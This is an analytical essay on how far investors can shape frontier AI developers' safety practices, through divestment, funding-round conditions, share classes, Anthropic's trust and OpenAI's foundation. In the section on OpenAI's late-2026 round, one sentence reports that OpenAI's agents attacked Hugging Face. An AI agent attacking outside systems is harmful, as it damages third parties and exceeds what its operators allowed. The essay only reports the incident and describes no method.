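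The disadvantage is that buying the shares also helps a harmful company grow. In a more recent version of *Socially Responsible Divestment*, the investor cannot commit in advance to what it will buy, and companies reform only if the investor's concern about harm is moderate. An investor who cares too little has no reason to reward reform, while one who cares a great deal will not buy shares even in a reformed company, and a company that foresees this has no reason to reform. A pension fund that considers all frontier AI development unacceptable would face the same problem, because no developer would believe its promise to invest in return for better testing.

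Raising a harmful company's cost of capital may even make its behaviour worse. Hartzmark and Shue found in *Counterproductive Sustainable Investing* that heavily polluting companies became more polluting when their financing costs rose, while companies that were already green improved little when their costs fell. One reason polluters got worse is that cleaner equipment costs money now and pays off later, whereas existing dirty production brings in cash at once. Green companies such as insurers, meanwhile, have few emissions to cut.

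A developer that is short of cash could respond similarly, by shortening its tests and releasing its next model sooner. This is an inference from evidence about pollution, and nobody has measured the equivalent effect for AI. But it suggests that investors should avoid penalties that leave a developer with less money and no way to earn it back by improving.

### Which assumptions fit AI developers?

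The assumption that other investors will step in currently fits large AI developers well. Demand for Anthropic's shares was far greater than the supply. Some of the replacement buyers are index funds, which buy a company because it belongs to a stock index, so an argument about its safety record won't stop them. The analytics firm Intropic expected these funds to buy up to 30% of the shares on offer by the end of 2026, according to The Korea Times.

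The assumption that one share is a close substitute for another fits frontier developers less well. Berk and van Binsbergen's correlation of 0.93 describes large baskets of companies, and Anthropic is the first frontier developer to list its shares without a larger business such as advertising behind it. As an invented example, suppose that frontier developers make up 3% of the stock market, that their shares have a correlation of only 0.6 with the rest, and that those shares are twice as volatile as the market. The full formula also multiplies the result by the square of relative volatility, here four. If investors with 10% of all wealth refused to hold frontier developers, the developers' cost of capital would rise by about 5 basis points. On the $81.3 billion that Anthropic raised in its main offering, this comes to about $42 million a year, which is less than Anthropic took in every six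 hours in the third quarter of 2026.

AI developers also need new money, whereas an oil company can often pay for its projects out of profits and ignore who trades its existing shares. Anthropic, for example, has depended on repeated fundraising. When a company sells new shares, an investor's refusal to buy them directly reduces the money it raises, unless another investor makes up the difference. Investors therefore have more influence before a large funding round than after it.

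Most of the models also assume many small investors, but some of Anthropic's investors are large and hard to replace. A hedge fund can buy the shares that a pension fund refuses, but if Google refused to invest and also withheld computing capacity, another investor's cash would not immediately replace the chips. However, suppliers such as Google earn money when a developer grows, so they have a reason to keep funding it.

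Oehmke and Opp assume that an investor can see whether a company uses a clean or dirty production method and can write that method into a contract. This is the assumption that fits AI developers worst. An investor can check whether a factory has installed a filter, but the strongest evidence about an AI developer often concerns training and internal testing that outsiders never see.

### Anthropic's offering as a test

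Anthropic's sale of shares in November 2026 looks like a chance to see how refusing to invest works in practice, because critics publicly opposed the sale. An opinion article in Common Dreams called for postponing the offering until Congress created a system of licences, independent safety evaluation, liability and financial backing for frontier AI. It argued that a company should not warn of catastrophe and then sell shares before any public authority could stop it from releasing a dangerous model. It also predicted that once pension and index funds owned the shares, millions of American households would have a financial reason to oppose a slowdown.

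In the week of the offering, an open letter urged people to reject Anthropic's "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of greater good", according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times. Protesters gathered outside the company's headquarters and near the Nasdaq stock exchange in New York. One protester, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had quit Anthropic in September, called for a ban on AI systems that improve themselves.

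The offering went ahead anyway. Mint reports that Anthropic increased the number of shares from 825 million to 980 million and priced them at $83, above its first range of $70 to $78, raising $81.3 billion. The banks then used their option to sell more shares, which added $12.2 billion, and a private sale to chip and cloud companies brought the total to around $120 billion.

The price shows only that enough buyers were willing to pay $83, which does not establish that investors did not care about safety. They had many other reasons to buy, including Anthropic's rapid revenue growth and the shortage of other ways to own part of a frontier developer. An analyst quoted by The Korea Times thought some simply did not want to miss out. Nobody can observe what the price would have been without the campaign. It might have been $83 or $85. The campaign also did not announce how much money its supporters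 would withhold, so we cannot compare the result with the size of the boycott.

The orders do show that Anthropic could easily have replaced a small group of investors who refused to buy. According to Hindustan Times, the investment company BlackRock asked for roughly $10 billion of shares and received about half. If investors who bought 6% of the main offering had refused, BlackRock's unfilled order alone could have covered their shares. Investors sometimes ask for more than they want when they expect to receive less, so BlackRock's spare demand may have been smaller. But the banks also turned some large institutions away entirely, and one small investor received four of the 200 shares he had requested.

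The shares opened at $111.50, closed the first day at about $97 and were trading below $83 within days. Critics might take more comfort from this drop, but the whole market was falling. On the first day, the Nasdaq composite lost 2.3% and the S&P 500 lost 2%, its sixth daily loss in a row. Jensen Huang had just resigned as head of the chipmaker Nvidia, and investors were asking whether spending on AI would pay off and whether cheaper open models would take Anthropic's customers.

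The structure of the offering could also have pushed the price down, even if no shareholder had worried about safety. Insiders other than the founders could sell about 315 million shares from the first day, nearly a third as many as the company had just sold. Some sellers may have had safety in mind, but the effect of their sales on the price cannot be separated from the effect of the rest.

The fall also cost Anthropic little at first, because it had already collected $83 a share. People who had bought at that price or higher bore the loss. A low price would hurt the company more if it wanted to sell more shares, or if its staff came to see their shares as worth less. Mint notes that Anthropic has raised so much money that its management may have little reason to change its priorities because of a weak share price.

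A lower share price before the sale would have mattered more. If Anthropic had sold the same 980 million shares at $70, the bottom of its first range, it would have received $12.7 billion less, or slightly more than two months of revenue at its third-quarter rate. Anthropic might have accepted a short delay to a model to avoid a loss of that size. For a rough estimate of how many investors would have had to refuse, suppose that a rise of one percentage point in the cost of capital lowers the share price by 25%. The drop from $83 to $70 then requires a rise of about 63 basis points. Using the invented figures for AI companies above, investors with about 58% of all wealth would have had to stay away. They would also have had to tell Anthropic beforehand what it could do to win them back.

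### Share prices after calls to slow down

Share prices might also show what investors think of slowing AI development. In September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote that companies must slow how fast they improve their models. If shares in SoftBank, a Japanese company with a large investment in OpenAI, fell after such a call, investors could be reacting to the prospect of lower sales at OpenAI, whether or not they thought OpenAI was careless. A chipmaker's shares could also fall because its customers would need fewer chips. Such falls would suggest that investors took the call seriously and expected a slowdown to cost them money, but would not show that they were rewarding caution.

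Other news on the same day makes these movements even harder to interpret. Researchers normally subtract the wider market's movement and look at a short period around the announcement, before other news arrives. This works poorly for AI companies because they now make up so much of the market that subtracting its movement removes part of the effect. Comparing one developer with another would help, but not for a call for the whole industry to slow down, which affects them all.

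Two months after Amodei called for a slowdown, investors bought Anthropic shares at a price above the initial price range. They may have doubted that a slowdown would happen, or thought that Anthropic would lose little if its rivals also slowed down. If thezvi reads the prospectus correctly, investors also had little reason to expect Anthropic to fall behind by slowing down alone.

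## What can investors demand in a private funding round?

An investor who wants a safety condition has the best chance of getting one in a private round, where the company and its investors negotiate a contract before anyone invests. They can put almost anything into that contract. People who bought Anthropic's shares in its public offering, by contrast, could only accept the company's terms or not buy.

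### From first offer to payment

A round usually begins with a lead investor, which negotiates the price and main terms and often contributes the largest sum. The lead first examines the company's accounts, contracts and legal risks. If the company is a frontier AI developer, the lead could also ask for unpublished test results and a list of security incidents. Smaller investors mostly accept the terms the lead has agreed, so they would struggle to add a safety condition later.

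The lead investor and the company write the main terms into a term sheet, a short and mostly non-binding document that lawyers turn into full contracts. Investors usually receive preferred shares, which carry rights that the common shares of founders and employees lack. For example, if an investor pays $100 million for 10% of a company and a rival later buys the whole company for $300 million, the investor can take back its $100 million instead of accepting 10% of the price, or $30 million. Preferred shares can also convert into common shares at a rate set in the contract. A safety condition could change that rate to give investors more common shares if the developer released an untested model.

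The lead investor often gets a seat on the board. The director it appoints could ask to see safety tests before each release, but has only one vote among several and owes a duty to the company, not just to the investor. Information rights entitle investors to regular accounts and budgets. A duty to report serious incidents within, say, three days could be added to these rights, and is probably the easiest safety term to obtain because it would take the developer little effort.

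Protective provisions are contractual rights that let investors veto specified decisions, such as selling the company. An investor could ask for a veto over any change that weakens the developer's safety framework, since a developer can otherwise rewrite its own promises. The two sides might still disagree about whether a change weakens the framework. A single investor can also sign a side letter, a separate agreement that gives it rights the others don't have. This suits a pension fund that is too small to shape the main contract but wants to receive incident reports.

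Investors can also pay in stages, called tranches, and make each one depend on what the company has done since the last.

### A tranche that depends on an outside evaluation

In this invented example, an investor commits $2 billion to a developer. In plain words, the contract might say:

> The investor pays $1.2 billion now and the other $800 million once an evaluator on the attached list has tested the developer's most capable model and confirmed in writing that the model stays below the attached danger limits. The developer will not release the model before then. If it does, the investor may buy the remaining shares for 10% less.

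The last sentence matters because a tranche is a sale, so a developer that fails the condition loses $800 million but keeps the shares it would have sold and can offer them to someone else. If its value has risen, it might gain by failing. OpenAI's valuation was $852 billion in March 2026, according to Sky News Arabia's *"OpenAI" تواجه صعوبة في إغلاق جولة تمويل بـ20 مليار دولار*, and $1.25 trillion in November, according to Mint's *OpenAI raises $11 billion at $1.25 trillion valuation*. That is a rise of about 47%, so a developer that had promised shares at the March price could have sold them elsewhere for much more.

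With the price cut, breaking the promise costs the developer's other owners $80 million. That might be enough to make a developer pay for an evaluation and wait a few weeks for the result. It would not persuade a company like Anthropic to hold back a finished model for three months, during which it owes nearly $18 billion for computing.

A developer could still get around the clause in several ways.

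| Way around the clause | Wording that would help |
|---|---|
| Submit a weaker model and keep the strongest for internal use | Cover every model above a stated amount of training computation, including unreleased ones |
| Call the release a "preview" for selected customers | Count any use by outsiders as a release |
| Give the evaluator two days and limited access | State the minimum time and access, and let the evaluator refuse to give an opinion |
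| Replace the model after it passes | Require a new test after any substantial change |
| Choose the most lenient evaluator on the list | Let a third party choose, and pay the fee in advance |

The investor should not choose the evaluator either, because it gets cheaper shares if the developer breaks the promise. But the investor is more likely to be too lenient than too strict. It can normally waive a condition that exists for its own benefit, and it may do so to keep the founders' goodwill and a place in the next round. The members of the public the test was meant to protect have no contract to enforce. An investor that wanted to bind itself could give a nonprofit the right to block a waiver, though this would make its offer less attractive to the developer.

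### Why popular companies can refuse

Suppose a developer wants to raise $10 billion and investors offer $30 billion. If the investors who ask for an outside evaluation account for no more than a third of the offers, the developer can turn them all down and still have at least twice the money it wants. *When Everyone Wants In*, a 2026 analysis by Goodwin, a law firm that works on venture deals, describes this kind of market. Private funds held a record $4.63 trillion of uninvested money in mid-2025, and many were competing for stakes in a few AI companies.

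Founders of those companies ask for control of the board and for shares with ten votes each. They also ask for vetoes over future financing, changes of direction, and the hiring and firing of executives. A founder with a veto over financing could block a later investor's safety conditions even if the rest of the board wanted the money. Investors' vetoes are getting narrower. Some apply only to a sale of the company that would return less than an agreed multiple of what the investors put in, so they protect investors against little besides a low price.

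Goodwin also describes rounds that combine two stages of funding in one set of documents, with a higher share price agreed in advance for the second stage. In the invented example above, the investor would instead pay less for the later shares if the developer broke its promise.

The most extreme reported case is Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company founded by Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer. *The new extreme in 'founder friendly' deals* (Garfinkle, 2025) relays a report that a planned $2 billion round would give Murati as many board votes as all the other directors combined, plus one. With four other directors, she would have five of the nine votes. The founding team's shares would also carry 100 times the normal number of votes. The Information describes her power as a veto over decisions such as accepting a takeover, firing executives and approving their pay.

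An investor's director who wanted to wait for an outside test could not outvote Murati, even with the support of every other director. A tranche or a contractual veto would still work, because neither depends on a board vote. So an investor in a founder-controlled company should focus more on the contract than on a board seat. Founder control can also help safety, since a careful founder can ignore investors who want a faster release, but this works only as long as the founder stays careful.

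Investors had financial reasons to accept these terms. Don Butler of Thomvest Ventures told Garfinkle that a company such as Microsoft might hire the whole team for one or two billion dollars, in which case investors could expect their money back, and that if things went well they would own part of the next Google. Another investor, Nnamdi Okike, doubted that such board control would spread, because it defeats the purpose of having a board. Greg Sands of Costanoa Ventures had already seen a similar arrangement at another company, which The Information identifies as a defence AI startup. Goodwin's analysis suggests that milder forms have become more common since, though only among the most sought-after companies. Investors could more easily obtain safety terms from most other startups, which still give them the usual protections, but these startups seldom train the most dangerous models.

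Small investors usually have even less say. Mint reports that OpenAI has been working with banks to raise money from wealthy individuals and retail investors. Such investors often join a pooled vehicle, a fund or company that collects their money and appears in the developer's records as a single shareholder. The manager holds any votes and information rights, and the members have a contract only with the manager. If a thousand doctors put $500 million into a developer this way, they could not demand a test report from it and would have to persuade the manager to negotiate for one before investing.

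Large investors can lack votes too. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX invested $500 million in Anthropic in its early years, far more than any other backer at that stage, and received non-voting shares. The Ford Foundation, Omidyar Network and Nathan Cummings Foundation later bought a small stake that gave them no specific governance or voting rights, according to ImpactAlpha's *How impact investments in Anthropic can strengthen responsible innovation in tech*. The article expresses hope that the foundations will influence Anthropic through advice and example, but it was published the month they announced the purchase, too early to show whether they had any influence.

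ImpactAlpha also argues that investors have the most influence early, before a company's habits are set. Goodwin finds that the most sought-after AI founders now have their greatest bargaining power at the first institutional round or earlier. Early investors may therefore have the best chance of shaping a founder's thinking but a poor chance of obtaining contractual rights. Those rights could be easier to get later, if the company needs more money than eager investors will provide.

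### What conditions did OpenAI accept?

When OpenAI raised $6.6 billion in October 2024, it asked investors not to fund five companies, including Anthropic, xAI and Safe Superintelligence, which was started by OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, according to *OpenAI asks investors to avoid five AI startups including Sutskever's SSI* (Hu, Tong and Cai, 2024). The request was not legally binding and did not cover existing investments. But a source quoted by Windows Central connected it to "allocation", meaning how many shares an investor would be allowed to buy. An investor who feared losing its allocation was in a poor position to ask for an outside evaluation.

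The request that investors stay with one developer also matters for anyone who hopes to reward the safest one. Clark notes in *Will OpenAI's Investor Terms Hurt Anthropic—or Help It?* that investors have increasingly backed several rival AI companies to spread their risk. A fund that owns part of both OpenAI and Anthropic could offer its next billion dollars to whichever accepts better testing, but not if it has agreed to stay with one of them.

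OpenAI's investors also obtained conditions. Investors in the 2024 round could reportedly ask for their money back if OpenAI did not become a conventional for-profit company within two years. In 2025, SoftBank said that a planned round of up to $40 billion could shrink to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year. OpenAI completed the restructuring that October. Investors can evidently make billions of dollars depend on how a developer organises itself, though in this case they wanted OpenAI to abandon a structure that limited what they could earn.

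Amazon's investment in OpenAI came closest to the hypothetical tranche. In February 2026 OpenAI announced that Amazon would invest $15 billion at first and another $35 billion "when certain conditions are met". Amazon had to buy the remaining shares once OpenAI either met certain milestones or listed in the United States, according to its filing, and could buy them sooner. GeekWire reported that Amazon would have five business days to pay after OpenAI met the milestones, but Amazon redacted the definition of the milestones from the public documents.

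A news report in February suggested that the conditions might include artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that performs at a human level. If so, $35 billion depended on how capable OpenAI's models became, which would have given OpenAI a reason to hurry. Amazon had paid the full amount by the end of July, although OpenAI had not gone public, and Amazon did not explain why, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon Completes $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI*. OpenAI may have reached the secret milestone, or Amazon may have chosen to invest without it.

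By the autumn, investors were in a stronger position. Dina (2026) reports in *OpenAI eyes a private round at a $1.5tn valuation* that OpenAI had postponed its listing and wanted a private round at a $1.5 trillion valuation, but investors offered $1.2 trillion. OpenAI then sought $30 billion at $1.4 trillion or more, and later cut this to at most $20 billion at $1.25 trillion. Sky News Arabia, citing the Financial Times, reports that OpenAI gave investors more time to decide and had an operating loss of about $13.5 billion in its latest quarter. OpenAI had received about $11 billion when Mint reported on the round in November.

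Investors used this bargaining power to get a lower price. If OpenAI sells $20 billion of shares at a valuation of $1.25 trillion instead of $1.4 trillion, the buyers get about $2.1 billion in extra shares. An outside evaluation would probably cost a small fraction of that, so the investors could have asked for one and still kept nearly all of the discount. They had reason to ask, since OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face only months before. None of the reports on the round mentions such a condition.

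### Why were the conditions commercial?

No publicly known condition in these rounds concerned safety. Investors may have agreed safety conditions privately, since side letters are confidential and Amazon's milestone remains secret. But it seems unlikely that many large tranches depend on safety, because a developer would have good reason to publicise one to reassure customers and regulators.

The main reason is probably that investors gain from commercial conditions, such as a listing that lets them sell their shares, while most of the benefit of safety goes to outsiders. Amazon also wanted OpenAI as a customer. In the same deal, OpenAI agreed to use two gigawatts of computing capacity based on Amazon's Trainium chips and to develop models for Amazon's products. A condition that slowed OpenAI down could have reduced its demand for those chips.

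Commercial conditions are also easier to write than safety conditions. Nobody can dispute whether a company has listed its shares, but the two sides could argue for months about whether a model is safe. That doesn't explain why investors haven't set simpler safety conditions, such as requiring a named evaluator to deliver a report or the developer to publish it, since both are easy to check.

### How much power do investors have?

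Investors may not control developers at all. *Determining the power of investors over Frontier AI Labs is strategically important*, a forum post from a 2024 research training programme, questions a common account of the AI race in which executives know the risks but investors force them to put profit first. The post accepts that profit-seeking companies tend to survive and attract capital, but this tendency holds only on average and over long periods. In the short run, investors often fail to stop a company from ruining itself, as FTX's did, and they might have little influence over a decision such as whether to train a particular model.

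Whether investors can control AI developers affects which policies would work. If they can, warning investors about catastrophic risks could change what developers do, and so could laws that make unsafe development less profitable. Investors with broad portfolios might also stop a developer from damaging the rest of the economy. If executives have escaped investors' control, these approaches will achieve less, and the executives' own judgement will matter more.

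One reply to the post recommended studying informal power. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, Microsoft apparently had no formal control over OpenAI. But it could threaten to hire OpenAI's employees and rebuild its products. It could also withhold future funding. Other investors would judge OpenAI by how it treated Microsoft. The same commenter thought that talented staff and their fascination with the work might matter more than capital. Microsoft's threat to hire them fits that view, because it was credible only if the employees would move.

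Another commenter pointed out that OpenAI told investors to view their money "in the spirit of a donation". The post's author replied that such a warning would count for little in court unless the company's structure supported it. OpenAI's restructuring supports this caution, since investors who had received the warning later obtained terms much closer to those of an ordinary company. Other commenters found the project too indirect, or wanted it to draw more on economic research into investors' attitudes to risk and lack of information.

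The rounds since then suggest that investors have considerable power over a developer's legal form and share price, but they provide much less evidence about investors' influence over individual models. A researcher could learn more by comparing what a developer did with board minutes and investors' messages from the weeks before a release, though outsiders rarely see such records.

### Did Anthropic's early backers make a difference?

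Some investors in Anthropic's first large round feared the technology they were funding. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led the $124 million round in 2021, and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz also took part. In Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups*, Tallinn said he wanted to "displace money that doesn't care". He argued for giving a board seat to Luke Muehlhauser, an AI safety researcher he trusted to represent his concerns, instead of taking one himself.

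By 2023 Tallinn thought this strategy had failed. Anthropic and the other developers he had funded did not sign an open letter calling for a six-month pause in advanced AI research. He still considered Anthropic the most careful developer and told Semafor that it had delayed its chatbot Claude to deal with safety concerns, but he did not claim that his investment caused the delay. When a later interviewer asked whether he had visited Anthropic's Dario Amodei and told him to stop, Tallinn said he didn't try because it wouldn't work.

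Critics have argued that backers like Tallinn did harm by helping another competitor into the AI race. In an online exchange, Tallinn replied that Anthropic could have raised as much elsewhere, perhaps at a better price. He suspected that its founders chose backers like him because they did not want venture capitalists' desire for profit to shape their early strategy. He added that having such investors might have helped with recruitment, but he wasn't sure. He also intended to spend his profits on AI safety, although he had found it hard to turn his shares into cash. Anthropic's listing may have made that easier.

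Tallinn has an obvious motive to believe that his money did not speed up a technology he fears, but his critic conceded that Anthropic could probably have raised a few hundred million dollars from venture capitalists anyway. Investors' later eagerness to fund the company makes this more plausible. If both are right, the early backers did little to bring Anthropic into existence. They may have spared it some commercial pressure in its first years, but that benefit would have faded as Google, Amazon and others invested far larger sums.

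The approval of investors concerned about AI safety may have been worth more to Anthropic than their money. Wei Dai, a computer scientist who has long written about AI risk, turned down an invitation to invest in Anthropic's first round, at a valuation of about $1 billion. He did not want to signal that starting another AI developer was a good idea, and he thought Anthropic had invited people concerned about AI safety partly to gain their implicit endorsement. If he was right, they could have offered that endorsement, which an ordinary venture fund could not supply, in return for a contractual right such as outside evaluation before each major release. There is no public evidence that any of them asked for such a right.

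## Who controls the frontier developers once investors have paid?

Investors without a contractual right to outside testing must rely on their ordinary powers as owners. In most companies each share carries one vote, shareholders elect the directors, and the directors can dismiss the chief executive. Shareholders who agree can therefore eventually change almost anything. At a frontier developer, how much power shareholders have depends on the control structure, which is the set of share classes, trusts and board rights that determine who governs the company.

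### Anthropic's five kinds of share

Anthropic says in its prospectus that its structure is new and that no public company offers a direct precedent, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*. Financial Express, citing the same prospectus, describes five classes of shares.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Financial stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and most other investors | One per share, together 49.9% of general votes | Yes |
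| F | Founder LLC, a company formed by the seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1% of general votes | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
| N | Strategic investors such as Google and Amazon | None, with a few legal exceptions | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Limited matters only | No |

Founder LLC's single share carries 50.1% of Anthropic's general votes, however many new shares the company sells. General votes cover shareholder proposals and the election of directors whom the trust does not choose. Each founder has one vote inside Founder LLC, so any four of them can decide how its share is voted.

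The seven founders also own Class A shares, which give each of them another 1.6% of the votes, according to Financial Express. That adds 11.2%, bringing the founders' total to 61.3% if they vote together. All other shareholders, including BlackRock, have the remaining 38.7%. Even if they all backed a resolution calling for independent tests, the founders could defeat it by voting together.

A split among the founders would help outside shareholders only if four founders sided with them. With three founders, the outsiders would reach 43.5% of the vote, but with four they would reach 95.2%, because the Class F votes would move as a block. Four founders can therefore decide any general vote, although together they own only about 13% of the Class A shares. Investors should also allow for the founders' voting power when reading results, since a proposal that receives 20% despite the founders'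 opposition has won just over half of the outside votes.

Outsiders can't improve their position by buying shares from Google or Amazon. Class N shares generally become Class A shares when an unrelated buyer acquires them, but all Class A shares together still carry 49.9% of the vote. The new votes would make each existing Class A vote count for less.

### What can the trust do?

The trust fills four of the seven seats on Anthropic's board. The holders of Class F and Class A shares fill the other three, which go to Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and a director whom Anthropic had not named in its September draft (The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*). The trustees cannot dismiss Dario Amodei themselves (NDTV Profit). They would have to persuade their four directors to do it, or replace them with people who would. The trust also appears to have no right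 of its own to block a model or a merger.

The trustees own no Anthropic shares, so they lose nothing if a delay costs the company money. They serve one-year terms and choose their own successors. In 2026 they included Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, and Richard Fontaine, a national security expert. thezvi describes the trust as a body for good governance but doubts that it serves AI safety.

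*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 Harvard Law Review chapter, examines who would act if the trustees were too lenient. According to Anthropic's lawyers, the company can sue them, and so can shareholders who have owned a large enough stake for long enough. But shareholders have little reason to sue trustees for allowing something dangerous and profitable.

A large enough majority of shareholders can also change the trust's powers without its consent. Anthropic presents this as a safeguard in case the design proves flawed. thezvi reads the prospectus to mean that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The employees' votes would come from Class E shares, whose number depends almost entirely on how much stock employees have pledged to charity. This gives more power to employees who have given up some of their profit, though they may still want their charities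 to receive as much as possible.

The founders' control could last for decades. A founder leaves Founder LLC by quitting, dying, selling too many shares or being removed for cause, such as misconduct. The special share begins to expire only when two or fewer founders or their successors remain. After that, directors will serve three-year terms in three groups, according to a Reuters report carried by KSL, so shareholders could replace only some of them each year.

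### Who can enforce a public benefit duty?

Anthropic and OpenAI are public benefit corporations, for-profit companies whose directors must balance shareholders' returns, the interests of people the company affects, and a stated public purpose. Anthropic's stated purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity.

Public benefit corporation status protects directors who want to be cautious. In 2010 a Delaware court struck down a defence that the founders of the advertising site Craigslist had set up against eBay, a minority shareholder. According to *AI Governance*, an essay by the venture fund Variant, the court held that directors of an ordinary company could not protect its "culture" at shareholders' expense. Directors of a public benefit corporation can answer such a complaint by pointing to the company's stated purpose. The extra protection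 may be small, because courts seldom second-guess any board that decides carefully and has no conflict of interest, according to the Harvard chapter.

The duty does much less to restrain directors who want to take risks. If Anthropic released a model against the advice of its safety staff, the staff, customers and the public would have no right to sue to enforce the public benefit purpose. Only shareholders could sue, and they would need to own at least 2% of the company or, if it is listed, at least $2 million of its shares.

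Anthropic's listing therefore made such a suit much easier to bring. At the $1.5 trillion valuation expected before the offering, a 2% stake would have cost $30 billion. At the closing price on 30 November, fewer than 19,000 shares were worth the required $2 million, which a small university endowment could afford. OpenAI is still private, so its shareholders need 2%, or about $25 billion of shares at the valuation in its latest funding round.

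The endowment would probably lose its case. According to jeanne-s (2026), a blogger who has compared the two companies' governance, it would have to prove that the directors had effectively ignored one of the interests they must balance, or had struck a balance that no rational person would choose. A board that had discussed the risks and recorded a plausible reason for the release would almost certainly be safe. If the endowment won, the court would order a change of course but award no damages, so few investors would want to pay the legal fees.

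Variant reports that no court has yet held a company to its public benefit purpose. Elon Musk, an early funder of OpenAI, sued it for betraying its original nonprofit mission. In May 2026 a jury found that he had sued too late, so the court never ruled on whether the mission was binding. Variant suggests writing a purpose that a judge could check, such as a promise to release frontier models only after a named safety evaluation.

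A company can also give up its public benefit status. xAI adopted the status in 2023 and had dropped it by May 2024, without publishing the progress reports that the status required. In a 2024 study of 19 listed public benefit corporations, the legal scholar Jens Dammann found that only four required more than a simple majority to weaken their purpose. If Anthropic has no such requirement, its founders' 50.1% would be enough to win the vote. But the board of a Delaware company must normally propose a charter change first, so the directors chosen by the trust could refuse.

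### What rights does OpenAI's foundation have?

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, partly so that it could hold back a dangerous model without answering to investors. Since its restructuring in October 2025, the business has been a public benefit corporation called OpenAI Group. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, appoints and dismisses the company's directors. In March 2026 the foundation owned 26% of the shares, Microsoft 27%, employees 25% and SoftBank 11%, according to jeanne-s.

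OpenAI's first restructuring plan, from December 2024, would have left the nonprofit with almost no control over the business. The attorneys general of Delaware and California used their authority over charities to negotiate better terms. On safety and security decisions, OpenAI's directors must put the mission ahead of profit, whereas Anthropic's may balance the two. The OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model even if the company considers it safe.

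The attorneys general also monitor whether OpenAI complies. They meet its leaders regularly, must receive 21 days' notice of major changes to the foundation's rights, and can hire experts at OpenAI's expense. This gives OpenAI an outside enforcer that owns no shares. Such an enforcer proved powerful in 2002, when Pennsylvania's attorney general sued to block a charitable trust from selling the chocolate maker Hershey. But jeanne-s expects the attorneys general to have much less influence over OpenAI now that the restructuring is complete.

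On paper, OpenAI's foundation has more power over an individual model than Anthropic's trust does, but it also has more to lose by using that power. At a valuation of $1.25 trillion, a 26% stake in OpenAI would be worth about $325 billion, although sales of new shares have probably reduced the foundation's percentage. If holding back a model lowered OpenAI's value by 1%, the foundation would have roughly $3 billion less for charity. Variant also doubts that the safety committee is independent of the managers it is supposed to check.

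### What happened when OpenAI's board used its power?

OpenAI's nonprofit board had no shareholders to answer to and no duty to maximise profit when it dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023. One director, Helen Toner, later said the board had acted to make OpenAI better able to achieve its mission. Many employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had promised jobs to every OpenAI employee. Altman returned five days after his dismissal, and most of the directors who had dismissed him soon left the board.

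OpenAI's employees had a financial reason to want Altman back. Some hoped to sell shares to outside investors, who began to withdraw after his dismissal and considered valuing the company's equity at zero. Employees sold shares the following February at a price that put the company's value at $80 billion, nearly three times the previous year's. Microsoft also owned a stake in OpenAI's future profits and supplied the computers it ran on. Altman had once said that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" without Microsoft's servers.

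The Harvard chapter calls such employees and suppliers "superstakeholders". They own a share of the profits, as investors do, but the company cannot easily replace them. The chapter argues that OpenAI and Anthropic protected their boards from ordinary shareholders but left them exposed to superstakeholders, who have similar financial interests and more power. It predicts that both companies will drift towards maximising profit as a result.

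The chapter describes its account of what happened inside OpenAI as speculation. Employees may have acted partly out of loyalty to Altman, or because they thought the board had explained itself badly. They might also have accepted postponing a model, which would have threatened the value of their shares much less than losing Altman and perhaps most of their colleagues. The episode is therefore strong evidence that a board can lose a fight over its chief executive, but weaker evidence that it would lose one over a safety test.

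Anthropic's trust could face similar opposition. Many employees own shares, and Google and Amazon supply much of the company's computing. If thezvi is right about the power to overrule the trust, Anthropic's founders and employees could vote to override it, much as OpenAI's employees got their board's decision reversed by threatening to leave.

### Founder control elsewhere

Three other frontier developers belong to companies whose founders have most of the power and which have no trust or foundation to check them.

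| Company | Who has control | Is there a separate body to protect a mission? |
|---|---|---|
| SpaceX, which owns xAI | Elon Musk, whose power the company's 2026 listing concentrated further | No, and xAI dropped its public benefit status in 2024 |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg, with about 13% of the shares and a majority of the votes | No |
| Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who have long held just over half of the votes through shares with ten votes each | No, and DeepMind's promised ethics board met once before Google replaced it |

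At Anthropic, seven people control general votes, rather than one or two, so no single founder can impose a decision. But the seven have worked together closely for years and chose one another as colleagues, so an investor should not count on them to disagree about a difficult release.

### Does protection from shareholders make a company safer?

The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales give a reason to protect managers from shareholders. Suppose a careful developer is worth $100 a share and a bidder offers $110 because it plans to cut testing. A shareholder who owns 50 shares would prefer the company to stay careful but knows that her shares will not decide the outcome, so she takes the extra $500. If enough shareholders do the same, the bidder wins. Managers who fear such a bid may cut testing themselves to raise the share price. Hart and Zingales call this process "amoral drift".

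Founder votes and trusts can prevent takeovers. A bidder could buy every Class A share that the founders do not own and still not control Anthropic. For the same reason, an activist hedge fund, which buys shares to push for higher profits, would fail to force faster releases.

Pressure for more caution would too. For years, shareholders raised children's safety at Meta's annual meetings, and the company resisted them. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety, according to The Straits Times. An earlier change might have spared both children and shareholders, but the activists did not have the votes to force one.

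Whether the protection helps therefore depends on who has power inside the company, and that can change. When Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, the contract gave an independent board authority over its social mission. The arrangement lasted 25 years. Then Unilever moved the business into a new company, Magnum, which decided the independent directors no longer qualified and removed them. The directors' powers were still in the contract, and the dispute is now in court. Variant concludes that a right to protect a mission is secure only if the people who hold it cannot easily be removed.

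By this standard, Anthropic's trust is fairly well protected from the chief executive, because the trustees choose their successors. It is less well protected from the founders and employees if they can rewrite its powers. OpenAI's safety committee has a clearer right to stop a release, but that right would matter little if the committee's members were reluctant to oppose the managers they work with.

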